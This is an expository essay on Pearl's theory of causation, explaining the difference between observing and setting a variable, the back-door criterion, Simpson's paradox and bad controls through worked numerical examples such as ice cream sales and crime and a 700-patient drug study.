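# Pearl's account of confounding, and why learning from observation can misrepresent interventions

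## Observing a value and setting a value

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out a mathematical theory of cause and effect in the 1990s. It rests on the distinction between what to expect of a variable Y when another variable X happens to have the value x, and what to expect of Y if somebody sets X to x. Ordinary probability theory has a notation for observing X but none for setting it, and people often use what they observed to predict what setting X would do. If X and Y share a common cause, that prediction can be wrong, and collecting more records does not shrink the error. Statisticians call this discrepancy confounding. It matters for any person or machine that learns from records of what happened and then acts on what the records seemed to show.

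### Conditional probability and latent variables

A variable is anything that can take different values from case to case, such as the temperature of a day or the age of a voter. The joint distribution of a set of variables assigns a probability to every combination of their values, so that P(x, y) is the probability of finding X = x and Y = y together. Conditioning restricts attention to some of the cases. P(y | x) is the probability that Y = y among the cases in which X = x, and its definition is

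P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x).

In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain conditioning as filtering a data set, using the 2012 US election as an example. Of 132.9 million voters, 51.3 million, or about 39 percent, were under 45. To find the share of under-45s among voters older than 29, one removes the 20.5 million voters aged 29 or younger and counts again, and the share falls to 27 percent. Filtering narrows the group being counted without changing anyone's age.

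Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability round. Since P(x, y) equals both P(y | x)P(x) and P(x | y)P(y), it follows that

P(x | y) = P(y | x) P(x) / P(y).

Bayes' rule is useful for reasoning from an effect back to its cause. In an example from the same textbook, a visitor to a casino hears a dealer shout "11". The call can only come from craps or roulette, and the casino runs equal numbers of each game. Two dice sum to 11 with probability 1/18, and a roulette wheel stops at 11 with probability 1/38. By the rule, the probability that the dealer is at a craps table rises from 0.5 before the shout to 0.679 after it.

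For someone who writes down only the shouts, the game is a latent variable, meaning one that influences the data but is missing from them. Latent variables are common in practice, and they often influence people's choices. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) describes farmers who insist on deciding for themselves which plots to fumigate against eelworms, a soil pest. Their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which the investigator does not know. Anyone who sees that a farmer fumigated a plot can therefore infer something about last year's eelworms there, just as the casino visitor can infer something about the table.

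### Structural equations and the causal graph

A joint distribution describes which values occur together and leaves out how they came about. Pearl's framework supplies the missing part with a structural causal model, a set of equations, one for each variable, that state how its value arises from its direct causes and a random disturbance. The general form of an equation is

xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, εᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, its "parents", and the disturbance εᵢ stands for everything else that affects Xᵢ and that the investigator has chosen to leave out. Pearl requires the disturbances to be independent of one another. If some omitted factor influences two of the variables, the requirement fails, and the investigator has to bring that factor into the model as a latent variable.

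The equals sign in such an equation has a direction, and Pearl reads it as "is determined by". Pearl and colleagues give the toy equation Z = 2X + 3Y, where Z is the salary an employer pays someone with X years of schooling and Y years in the profession. Rearranging it as X = (Z − 3Y)/2 is correct algebra but absurd as a causal claim, since raising an employee's salary does not add years to their schooling.

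A causal graph draws the same model with a point for each variable and an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears on the right-hand side of the equation for Y. The graphs in this account contain no cycles, so no variable causes itself, even indirectly. A graph omits the form of the functions and the size of the effects. This is often an advantage, because people can agree that one thing influences another without knowing by how much. Most would agree that sex influences height and that height influences performance at basketball, but few could put numbers on either influence. Leaving out an arrow from X to Y is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it means that X has no direct influence on Y at all, and the investigator has to defend that assumption from knowledge of the subject.

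Graph and probabilities meet in a rule that follows from the independence of the disturbances. In any model with an acyclic graph, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional only on that variable's parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ).

For a chain X → Y → Z, the joint distribution is the product P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y). Each factor corresponds to one equation, and so to one mechanism in the world. This lets us calculate the effect of changing one mechanism while leaving the others alone.

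### Ice cream, crime and the weather

*The Effects of Interventions*, the third chapter of the textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), opens with the correlation between ice cream sales and violent crime. Both are more common in hot weather. The graph is X ← Z → Y, where Z is the temperature, X is ice cream sales and Y is the crime rate, with no arrow between X and Y.

Suppose an analyst selects the days when sales were low. Most of them will be cold days, and because crime is lower on cold days, the crime rate in the selection will be below the yearly average. Selecting days this way is called conditioning, and it changes nothing in the city.

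Now suppose the city shuts every ice cream shop. Sales are then low all year, so low sales no longer indicate anything about the temperature. The closure does not cool the weather, and crime in this model depends on the weather and not on ice cream, so the crime rate does not change. Under observation, sales and crime were connected by a path that ran backwards from sales to the weather and then forwards to crime. Pearl calls this a back-door path, and the closure cuts it.

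Pearl's definition of an intervention generalises this. The operation do(X = x), or do(x) for short, deletes the equation for X from the model and replaces X with the constant x in the remaining equations. In the graph, this removes every arrow into X. Arrows out of X remain, so the new value still affects the variables that X causes. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of Y = y in the altered model, where X takes the value x in every case, regardless of its usual causes.

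The definition assumes that the intervention acts on X alone. But shop closures, for example, might put young people out of work, and unemployment might affect crime independently of ice cream. The textbook gives the example of a patient who receives a drug against religious objections and may respond differently from one who took it willingly. The model needs to include such side effects, and critics of the framework doubt that deleting one equation can often represent a real policy accurately.

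Because each equation has its own factor in the product, deleting an equation amounts to striking out a factor. This is the truncated product formula. For an intervention that sets one variable or several,

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(x)) = ∏ P(xᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable that the intervention does not set,

for combinations of values that agree with x; any other combination has probability zero. In the ice cream model the distribution before the intervention is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z). Closing the shops removes the middle factor and leaves

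P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) P(y | z).

If sales had also influenced crime, the last factor would have been P(y | x, z), and the set value x would have stayed in the formula.

### The two probabilities on one set of numbers

In this example, each variable takes one of two values, and the numbers are invented. Half of all days are hot. Sales are high on 80 percent of hot days and 20 percent of cold ones. Crime is high on 60 percent of hot days and 20 percent of cold ones, regardless of sales. In the structural equations, Z = 1 for a hot day, and U and V are independent random numbers uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The model sets X = 1 (high sales) when U is below 0.2 + 0.6Z, and Y = 1 (high crime) when V is below 0.2 + 0.4Z. The expected counts over 1,000 days are as follows:

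| Weather | Sales | Days | Days with high crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | High | 400 | 240 |
| Hot | Low | 100 | 60 |
| Cold | High | 100 | 20 |
| Cold | Low | 400 | 80 |

Conditioning on low sales means keeping only the second and fourth rows. These cover 500 days, of which 140 had high crime, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.28. Of the 500 days with high sales, 260 had high crime, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.52. Sales therefore help predict crime, but a reader who mistook the difference for an effect would conclude that high ice cream sales raise the probability of high crime by 24 percentage points.

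To compute the intervention, strike out the factor for sales and sum over the weather:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40.

The same calculation for do(X = 1) also gives 0.40. This is the overall share of high-crime days in the table (400 of 1,000), and ice cream policy cannot change it.

A comparison of two divisions shows where the numbers part. Conditioning divides the probability of each combination by P(x), which is the same for hot and cold days. Intervening divides it by P(x | z), which depends on the weather, since

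P(z, y | do(x)) = P(x, y, z) / P(x | z).

Cold days with low sales make up 0.4 of the total. Conditioning on low sales divides this by P(X = 0) = 0.5, which gives cold days a weight of 0.8. Intervening to set sales low divides it by P(X = 0 | cold) = 0.8 instead, which gives them a weight of 0.5, their true share of the year. Hot days with low sales make up 0.1 of the total, and their weight is 0.2 under conditioning and 0.5 under intervention. The intervention formula gives these days more weight because they rarely occur without interference. The records must include some of them, because if P(x | z) is zero, there are no days to reweight.

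Observing a value and setting it sometimes give the same probability. Temperature has no parents in this graph, so do(Z = 1) deletes an equation with no causes in it, and P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) and P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) are both 0.6. The probabilities differ when crime is the variable observed or set. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a high-crime day was hot is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75. If a gang arranged for high crime every day, the share of hot days would still be 0.5, because setting a variable does not change its causes, although observing it can be evidence about them.

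### What a perfect forecast leaves open

Suppose a forecaster has watched this city for so long that sampling error no longer matters, and the forecaster's model gives exactly 0.28 for days with low sales and 0.52 for days with high sales. Nobody who sees only the sales figures can do better. A police chief who plans patrols by those figures should rely on the model, but a council that hopes to reduce crime by closing the shops should not. The council would expect a fall from 0.40 to 0.28, when closing the shops would bring no fall at all. More records would not correct this mistake, because 0.28 is already the right figure for days when sales happen to be low.

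The forecaster is right about the distribution that produced the data, but closing the shops replaces that distribution with a different one. If the model stays in use after the closure, its input will be low sales every day, so it will always predict a 0.28 probability of high crime, while high crime will occur on 40 percent of days. A model that was perfect under passive observation then fails even as a forecast, because somebody closed the shops partly on the basis of its predictions.

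Recording the temperature helps, but settling the matter requires a further assumption. The joint distribution of all three variables equals both P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z) and P(x) P(z | x) P(y | z). The two products give the same probability to every row of the table, so their forecasts are identical and cannot be used to choose between them. They disagree once the factor for sales is removed. The first product, which begins with the weather, becomes P(z) P(y | z) and gives 0.40. The second, which begins with sales, becomes P(z | x) P(y | z) and gives 0.28, which would be correct if ice cream sales determined the weather. Choosing between them requires knowing which variable responds to which, and the arrows in the graph record this.

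The ice cream example is easy and a little misleading because everyone has that knowledge about the weather. *The Effects of Interventions* also discusses a University of Winnipeg study which found that teenagers who send many text messages tend to score as more "shallow". Media outlets reported that texting makes teenagers shallow, which is a claim about do(x). The correlation is consistent with that claim, but it is equally consistent with shallow teenagers being drawn to texting, or with some common factor causing both. In either of those cases, taking the phones away would leave the teenagers as shallow as before. Even perfect accuracy in predicting shallowness from message counts would not distinguish between the three explanations.

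### Where the idea came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the statistics of the 1920s and above all to the American biologist Sewall Wright, whose paper of 1921 Pearl cites as a source for structural equations. The step from equations to interventions came out of economics. In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo examined a pair of equations in which two quantities influence each other:

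y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂.

Haavelmo showed that ax differs from the average value of Y among cases with X = x. With a = b = 0.5 and independent disturbances of equal variance, for example, the slope of Y on X in observed data is 0.8. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, describes how Haavelmo explained the meaning of a by turning from "passive predictions" to "a problem of government planning". If a government holds x at a level it chooses, the equation for x no longer applies but the equation for y still does. Each unit change in x then changes y by a, which is 0.5 in the example rather than 0.8. Haavelmo then analyzed a government that uses its spending to keep national income fixed, changing only the equation for income and keeping those for consumption and private investment.

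A year later, in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) argued more generally that a system of equations with economic names becomes economics only when its author has in mind an experiment that one could at least imagine arranging. Economists can seldom run such an experiment. Haavelmo called the economist "a rather passive observer" who must rely on data that other people collected for other purposes, and compared this to dropping stones through air to test the law for bodies falling in a vacuum.

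In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, Wold and Strotz (1960) examined when a parameter in a system of simultaneous equations has a causal interpretation. They proposed treating a system of mutual influences as an approximation to an underlying chain of causes, or as a description of that chain's equilibrium. Pearl credits them with proposing the operation that became do(x), "wiping out" the equation for the controlled variable instead of adjusting it as Haavelmo had.

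Acceptance was slow. Pearl recounts a 1992 dispute between the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth over the same coefficient a. Goldberger held that ax is the expected value of Y if x were fixed. Wermuth replied that it cannot mean that, since it differs from the conditional expectation. Each quoted Haavelmo against the other. Pearl thinks both had a point, because the coefficient has no meaning as a property of the joint distribution, which was the only place statisticians of the time were willing to look for one. Pearl is an interested party, but the dispute does show two experts using one equation for two different quantities, with no agreed notation to distinguish them.

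By then the truncated product formula already existed in other forms. The epidemiologist James Robins had derived it in 1986 from a model built on trees of events, and called it the G-computation formula. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines stated it for causal graphs in 1993 as their Manipulation Theorem, and reported that Stephen Fienberg had independently conjectured it in a seminar two years earlier. Pearl acknowledges all of them in his 1995 *Biometrika* paper, where he derives the formula by deleting equations and writes the intervention as set(x) instead of the do(x) used in later work. With this formula, an investigator who has recorded every parent of the manipulated variable can compute the effect of an intervention from observational data alone. Most of the paper concerns the harder case of the fumigated oat fields, where one of the parents is unobserved.

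## Confounding and the back-door criterion

Using the truncated product formula requires data on every direct cause of the manipulated variable, which investigators seldom have. When one of the causes is unrecorded, as last year's eelworm population was for the oat fields, investigators can sometimes measure and adjust for a different variable instead. Finding such a variable requires a rule for reading from the graph how two variables come to be associated.

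### Chains, forks and colliders

A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. The directions of the two arrows that meet at a variable in the middle of a path determine how that variable affects the association.

In a chain, X → M → Y, X affects Y through M, and conditioning on M blocks the path. Suppose a fumigant raises the oat yield only by killing eelworms. Fumigated plots then yield more than others, but the difference disappears among plots with the same number of surviving eelworms.

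In a fork, X ← Z → Y, the middle variable is a common cause, as temperature was for ice cream sales and crime. Sales help predict crime over the whole year, but not among hot days alone or cold days alone. Conditioning on Z blocks this path too.

A collider, X → C ← Y, works the opposite way. The path starts out blocked, and conditioning on C opens it. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates this with two independent tosses of fair coins. If a truthful witness reports that at least one coin landed tails, three equally likely outcomes remain. The first coin shows tails in two of them, so its probability of tails is 2/3. Learning that the second coin landed heads raises that probability to 1, and learning that it landed tails lowers it to 1/2. The coins are now dependent, although neither affects the other. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson,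 who described it in 1946. A weaker dependence arises when the witness is right only nine times out of ten, because any consequence of a collider is evidence about the collider.

A single definition covers all three cases. Pearl restates it in the 1995 paper from earlier work on graphs and probability. Call a variable a descendant of W if one can reach it from W by following arrows forwards. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains at least one variable W such that either

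- W is a collider on the path, and neither W nor any descendant of W is in Z; or
- W is not a collider on the path, and W is in Z.

A single such variable blocks the whole path. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, Pearl says that Z d-separates them, and X and Y are then independent given Z in every distribution that the graph can generate. Whether a variable is a collider depends on the path, since two arrows may meet at W on one path while W is the middle of a fork on another.

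### The criterion

Any effect of X on Y travels along paths that leave X by an outgoing arrow and follow the arrows forwards. A path that contains an arrow into X cannot carry an effect of X, but it can make X and Y associated. The back-door criterion picks out sets of variables that remove this second kind of association and leave the effect intact. A set Z satisfies it relative to X and Y if

1. no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
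2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X.

Whenever Z satisfies the criterion, the effect of X on Y is identifiable, and the adjustment formula gives it:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The formula averages the probability of Y = y among cases with X = x across the levels of Z, weighting each level by its share of the whole population. If no open path between X and Y has an arrow into X, the empty set satisfies the criterion and the formula reduces to P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x).

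*The Effects of Interventions* gives an example in which the variable to adjust for is not a cause of X. Socioeconomic status influences both whether patients take a drug (X) and their weight, which in turn affects recovery (Y). The back-door path is X ← status → weight → Y. The study recorded weight but not status, and adjusting for weight alone is sufficient because it blocks this path. If the study had recorded both and the graph were correct, adjusting for either would give the same answer apart from sampling error. A difference too large to be sampling error would therefore show that the graph was wrong.

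### Deriving the adjustment formula

Take the simplest graph with confounding, in which Z influences both X and Y, and X also influences Y. Let Z be a patient's sex, X the taking of a drug and Y recovery. Write P_m for probabilities in the altered model, where the intervention has removed the arrow from Z to X and every patient has X = x. The textbook's derivation rests on two quantities that the intervention leaves unchanged:

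P_m(z) = P(z) and P_m(y | x, z) = P(y | x, z).

The first equation holds because giving people a drug does not change how many of them are men. The second holds because a man or woman responds to the drug in the same way whether the patient chose it or a doctor imposed it. The derivation then takes four steps.

P(y | do(x)) = P_m(y | x), by the definition of an intervention

= Σ_z P_m(y | x, z) P_m(z | x), by the law of total probability

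= Σ_z P_m(y | x, z) P_m(z), because X no longer depends on Z in the altered model

= Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), by the two invariances.

Every term in the last line refers to the original population, so an investigator can estimate it without intervening on anyone.

The same argument works for any graph if Z is the full set of X's parents. To prove the back-door criterion in general, we have to show that another set can stand in for the parents. Let T be the parents of X, some of them perhaps unrecorded, and let Z be a set that satisfies the criterion. Start from the formula for the parents and split each term according to the value of Z:

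P(y | do(x)) = Σ_t Σ_z P(y | x, t, z) P(z | x, t) P(t).

A variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Z contains no descendants of X (condition 1), so P(z | x, t) = P(z | t).

The other simplification uses condition 2. Suppose that some path from a parent of X to Y stayed open after we conditioned on X and Z. It could not run forwards through X, because conditioning on X blocks that route. Any other open path from the parent would yield an open path from Y into X through the back door, and condition 2 excludes those. So once we know X and Z, the parents tell us nothing more about Y, and P(y | x, t, z) = P(y | x, z). Substituting both results gives

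P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) Σ_t P(z | t) P(t) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The parents have dropped out of the formula, and nobody needs to have measured them.

### Seven hundred patients

The textbook applies the formula to 700 patients, half of whom took a drug.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81 of 87 recovered (93%) | 234 of 270 recovered (87%) |
| Women | 192 of 263 recovered (73%) | 55 of 80 recovered (69%) |
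| All patients | 273 of 350 recovered (78%) | 289 of 350 recovered (83%) |

The story is fictional, but its counts come from a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments published in 1986, which *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) reproduces. The men in the story correspond to patients with small stones, and the women to patients with large stones.

In the bottom row the drug looks harmful, because the recovery rate is about five points lower among those who took it. Yet among both men and women, those who took the drug recovered more often than those who did not. The overall result is reversed because women, who recovered less often than men with or without the drug, made up three quarters of those who took it and less than a quarter of those who did not.

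Men are 357 of the 700 patients, or 51 percent. If sex is the only common cause of taking the drug and recovering, the adjustment formula gives

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 = 0.832,

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 = 0.782.

The drug raises the recovery rate by five percentage points. (These are the textbook's figures, which use rounded percentages. The exact counts give 0.833 and 0.779.)

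This kind of reversal, in which an association has one direction in every subgroup and the opposite direction in the whole group, is called Simpson's paradox. Edward Simpson discussed it in 1951, though in Pearl's account, the associations in his example and in earlier ones by Karl Pearson and Udny Yule disappear rather than reverse. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel noted a true reversal in 1934, and Colin Blyth called it a paradox in 1972. Pearl says that students soon get used to the arithmetic, but that the treatment decisions the table seems to support still disturb people. A doctor who believed every row would prescribe the drug to men and to women, but not to patients whose sex was unrecorded.

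The intuition that no drug can behave like this is correct, and the adjustment formula proves it. The effect on the whole population is

Σ_z [P(y | x₁, z) − P(y | x₀, z)] P(z),

where x₁ stands for taking the drug and x₀ for not taking it. If every bracket is positive, the sum is positive. Pearl calls this the sure-thing theorem. It requires that the action leave the sizes of the subgroups unchanged, which is true of a drug and the sex of its users. The bottom row of the table can contradict the other rows only because it averages them with one set of weights for those who took the drug and a different set for those who did not.

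### The size of the error

The same comparison of weights gives an exact expression for how far observation misleads. By the law of total probability,

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x).

Subtracting the adjustment formula leaves

P(y | x) − P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) [P(z | x) − P(z)].

Each bracket measures how much more common a level of Z is among cases with X = x than in the population. When Z takes only the values 0 and 1, the two brackets are equal and opposite, and the error becomes a product:

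[P(Z = 1 | x) − P(Z = 1)] × [P(y | x, Z = 1) − P(y | x, Z = 0)].

A single two-valued variable Z therefore causes confounding only if it is imbalanced among those with X = x and also makes a difference to the outcome. If either factor is zero, there is no error, however large the other is.

Men made up 87/350 = 0.249 of the patients who took the drug, against 0.510 of all patients, an imbalance of −0.261. Among patients who took the drug, men recovered more often than women by 0.931 − 0.730 = 0.201. Multiplying the imbalance by this gap gives an error of −0.053, which matches the direct subtraction 0.780 − 0.833. Among patients who did not take the drug, the imbalance is +0.261 and the gap is 0.179, so the error is +0.047, which matches 0.826 − 0.779. The table therefore understates recovery with the drug and overstates recovery without it. Together the two errors shift the comparison by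 ten points, turning a benefit of 5.4 points into an apparent harm of 4.6.

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not confounding error, because every term in the formula for confounding error is a probability in the population. For a recovery rate of 0.78 measured on 350 patients, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the rate it estimates, is about 0.022. With 35,000 patients it falls to 0.0022, but the estimate approaches 0.780, while the correct answer to the question about the drug's effect is 0.833. In the small study, a conventional 95 percent interval runs from 0.737 to 0.823 and just misses the correct answer. In the large study, it runs from 0.776 to 0.784, which makes the investigator much more confident in the wrong number.

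Averaging over many studies fails for the same reason. If women are more likely than men to take the drug in every hospital, every hospital's estimate tends to err in the same direction, and the mean of a hundred such estimates also approaches 0.780. Including hospitals where men are more likely to take the drug might cancel the errors, but this isn't guaranteed.

When a coin decides who takes the drug, P(z | x) equals P(z) for every variable that existed beforehand, including variables nobody has thought of, so each bracket is zero. A particular trial may still put more men in one group by chance, but the imbalance is equally likely to go either way and tends to shrink as the trial grows. Investigators often adjust for variables such as sex in randomised trials to reduce this chance variation.

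### When adjusting does harm

Subgroup comparisons are not always safer than pooled ones, though the example of the 700 patients may suggest that they are. *The Effects of Interventions* shows this by replacing sex with a patient's blood pressure at the end of the study. The drug (X) now affects blood pressure (Z), so the arrow runs from X to Z, and the graph has no arrow into X.

The same counts can describe a different case, in which the row for men stands for patients with normal blood pressure and the row for women stands for patients with high blood pressure. Only 25 percent of those who took the drug ended the study with normal pressure, against 77 percent of those who did not. Nothing influences who takes the drug in this model, so the drug must be responsible for the difference. It raises blood pressure, which hinders recovery, but it also helps patients in some other way, which is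 why those who take it do better at each level of blood pressure. The bottom row shows the combined effect, a fall in recovery from 83 to 78 percent. Adjusting for blood pressure would remove the harm that the drug does through blood pressure and wrongly suggest an overall benefit of five percentage points. *The Effects of Interventions* points out that the adjusted figure would be right if blood pressure caused people to seek treatment.

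So the same 700 records support prescribing the drug in one story and withholding it in the other. Pearl credits the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing in 1981 that no statistical criterion can determine which table an investigator should consult. Their example used plants, with height as the variable that the treatment affected. They tried to describe the missing information in terms of which individuals are exchangeable, and they avoided causal language because they thought the concept of causation was poorly defined.

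Zaman, in *Simpson's Paradox*, describes the opposite case, a toxic drug that helps patients overall by lowering their blood pressure. He then applies the reasoning to a simplified version of a well-known dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley. Suppose engineering admits 80 percent of women and 60 percent of men, while humanities admits 40 percent of women and 20 percent of men. If nine in ten women apply to humanities and nine in ten men to engineering, the university admits 44 percent of women and 56 percent of men. Here sex affects the choice of department, so the overall figures include any effect of sex through that choice, and adjusting for department removes it. Someone who wants to know whether departments favour women needs the figures by department. Even these could mislead, since Zaman shows that identical figures could arise if admission depended only on test scores, and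 sex influenced both the scores and the choice of department.

It would be natural to conclude that one should adjust for everything that comes before the treatment and nothing that comes after. M-shaped graphs show that this rule fails as well. Their typical form is

X ← A → Z ← B → Y,

which looks like the letter M when one draws A and B above the other variables. Z is a collider on the only back-door path. The path is blocked until somebody adjusts for Z.

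Suppose half of all people worry about their health (A) and half have a weak heart (B), independently of each other. Everyone with either trait goes for a check-up (Z), and nobody else does. Later, worriers take a food supplement (X) with probability 0.8, and other people with probability 0.2. People with a weak heart develop chest pain (Y) with probability 0.8, and others with probability 0.2. The supplement does nothing, and the unadjusted comparison correctly shows no effect, since 50 percent of both takers and non-takers develop chest pain.

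Adjusting for the check-up makes a useless supplement appear to prevent chest pain in one person in eight. Among the quarter of people who did not have a check-up, 20 percent have chest pain whether or not they take the supplement. Among those who did, 53 percent of supplement users and 70 percent of non-users have chest pain. Weighting these groups by one quarter and three quarters gives 45 percent for users and 57.5 percent for non-users. This happens because someone who had a check-up but does not take the supplement is probably not a worrier, which makes it more likely that a weak heart was the reason for the check-up.

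Adjusting for worry or heart condition along with the check-up would close the path again. In some graphs, the investigator must adjust for a collider. If the check-up also led people to take the supplement and prevented some chest pain, it would be a common cause as well as a collider. The investigator would then have to adjust for it together with worry, heart condition or both.

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024) address this problem for users of regression in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*. A "bad control" is an added variable that moves a coefficient away from the effect the coefficient is meant to represent. Blood pressure and the check-up are both bad controls in the examples above. A long list of controls does not in itself prevent this error. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades than non-smokers of the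 same age, and higher grades than non-smokers of the same age and parental income. He also gives a graph in which adjusting for five variables one after another can reverse the association at every step, with the correct answer alternating between the pooled data and the subgroups.

### Selection, chance and reverse causation

A misleading association can have sources other than confounding, and they call for different remedies. One is selection bias, which arises from the way cases enter the data. Suppose the only records of the supplement come from the clinics that carried out the check-ups. An analyst who adjusts for nothing will find chest pain in 53 percent of users and 70 percent of non-users, because using only clinic records already conditions on the collider. P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are equal in the whole population, so there is no confounding, but the analyst never sees P(y |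 x), and more clinic records will not help.

Randomisation prevents confounding, but it does not prevent bias from selection that happens afterwards. If a drug has side effects that drive frail patients out of a trial, staying in the trial is a collider, because it depends on both treatment and frailty. The patients who remain in the treated group will be less frail than those who remain in the control group, even though assignment was random.

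More data of the same kind will remove only one of these sources, chance. Pearl's 1995 paper makes this distinction in the oat-field example, where the farmers' choices bias the comparison "regardless of sample size".

Reverse causation means that Y influences X, as when shallow teenagers take to texting. Setting X then doesn't change Y, so P(y | do(x)) is P(y). The path X ← Y has an arrow into X, but no variable lies between them to condition on, so no adjustment can block it. Knowing the order of events often helps. If shallowness at thirteen encourages both texting at fourteen and shallowness at fifteen, then the earlier shallowness is a common cause of the later two, and an investigator who has recorded it can adjust for it.

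### What counts as a confounder

Confounding is a property of the relation between X and Y in a given graph, but researchers also call individual variables confounders. Textbooks traditionally applied the word to any variable that precedes the exposure, is associated with it, and is associated with the outcome among people with the same exposure. The check-up meets this definition. It comes before the supplement, and 60 percent of people who had a check-up take the supplement, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't. Chest pain is also more common among people who had a check-up, whether or not they take the supplement. Yet adjusting for the check-up makes a correct estimate wrong.

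In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) proposed two requirements that a definition of "confounder" must meet for the word's ordinary use to make sense. Controlling for all the confounders should be enough to remove confounding, and controlling for each confounder should, in some context, remove or reduce bias. They tested six definitions from the literature against these requirements. A generalised version of the traditional definition meets the first requirement, given a technical assumption, but the M-shaped graph shows that it fails the second.

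Defining a confounder as any variable that blocks a back-door path also fails. Suppose C₁ influences the exposure A, the outcome Y and another variable C₂, which also influences A. Then C₂ blocks the path A ← C₂ ← C₁ → Y, but the path A ← C₁ → Y stays open unless one controls for C₁. Controlling for C₁ blocks both paths, so adjusting for C₂ as well is unnecessary. In a numerical example by VanderWeele and Shpitser, the true effect is 0.250 and the unadjusted estimate is 0.266. Adjusting for C₂ alone makes the estimate slightly worse, at 0.269.

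Defining a confounder instead as a variable that belongs to every adequate adjustment set is too strict. When a back-door path runs through two variables in a row, controlling for either one can block it, so neither is necessary. The definition then implies that an obviously confounded comparison has no confounders.

Applied researchers often decide whether to adjust for a variable by checking how much the adjustment changes the estimate. Under the "10 percent rule", they discard the variable if the change is less than a tenth. The M-shaped graph shows that a large change can make the estimate worse, and another example from the same paper shows that an unchanged estimate doesn't rule out confounding. In that example, the outcome has probability 0.3 when the exposure is imposed and 0.2 when it is withheld, but the observed probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. Both are too high by 0.1, so the observed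 difference is correct and adjustment doesn't change it, even though each probability is confounded.

VanderWeele and Shpitser define confounders using sets of variables, in a proposal close to one that James Robins and Hal Morgenstern made in 1987. A set is sufficient if, among people who are alike on all its members, exposure is independent of what each person's outcome would be under any given exposure. Adjusting for such a set gives the true effect. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. A confounder is a pre-exposure variable that belongs to at least one minimally sufficient set. VanderWeele and Shpitser proved that controlling for all such variables removes confounding in every causal graph. Each confounder is also useful by definition, since dropping it from its minimal set would bring the confounding back. They suggest the name "surrogate confounder"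 for a variable that can reduce bias but never complete its removal, because it is only a proxy for a true confounder.

On this definition, sex is a confounder in the story of the 700 patients, while blood pressure at the end of the study and the check-up are not. Whether a variable is a confounder can also depend on which other variables the analyst conditions on. Worry and a weak heart are not confounders for the supplement and chest pain, but both become confounders once the analyst conditions on the check-up. All these classifications depend on the causal graph. VanderWeele and Shpitser acknowledge that, without experiments or strong assumptions, observational data cannot in general show whether a variable is a confounder under any of the six definitions.

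## What observation alone cannot settle

Every adjustment described so far relied on a causal graph that somebody drew from knowledge of the subject. Two small models show that without such knowledge, the records, however many, may be compatible with quite different effects.

### Two models that fit the same records

Pearl calls the effect of X on Y identifiable, for a given causal graph, if the observed distribution always determines P(y | do(x)). The definition covers every distribution that the graph allows and that gives each combination of observed values a positive probability. One can prove that an effect is not identifiable by finding two models that fit the graph and produce the same observed distribution but give different values for P(y | do(x)).

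In the hidden-coin model, a fair coin U lands where nobody records it. X equals U, and so does Y, except that Y takes the wrong value in a random 10 percent of cases. In the copying model, X is itself a fair coin, and Y copies X, again with 10 percent errors. Both models produce this distribution:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Now set X to 1. In the hidden-coin model this does nothing to the coin, which Y still follows, so

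P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

In the copying model, Y follows the new value of X, and the probability is 0.9.

Both models fit a graph in which X influences Y and a latent U influences both, because an equation may ignore one of its arguments. The ambiguity remains even if every arrow must have an effect. Suppose Y follows X in a fraction s of cases and U in the rest. X and U always agree until somebody intervenes, so the observed table is the same for every s. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.5 + 0.4s, so every value between 0.5 and 0.9 is compatible with the records.

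More data cannot help, because each record is equally probable under both models. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely will still think so after a billion records. A larger statistical model does not help either, because it can only approximate the observed distribution more closely, and both causal models already match that distribution exactly. Any single estimate of P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) will be wrong by at least 0.2 under one of the two models.

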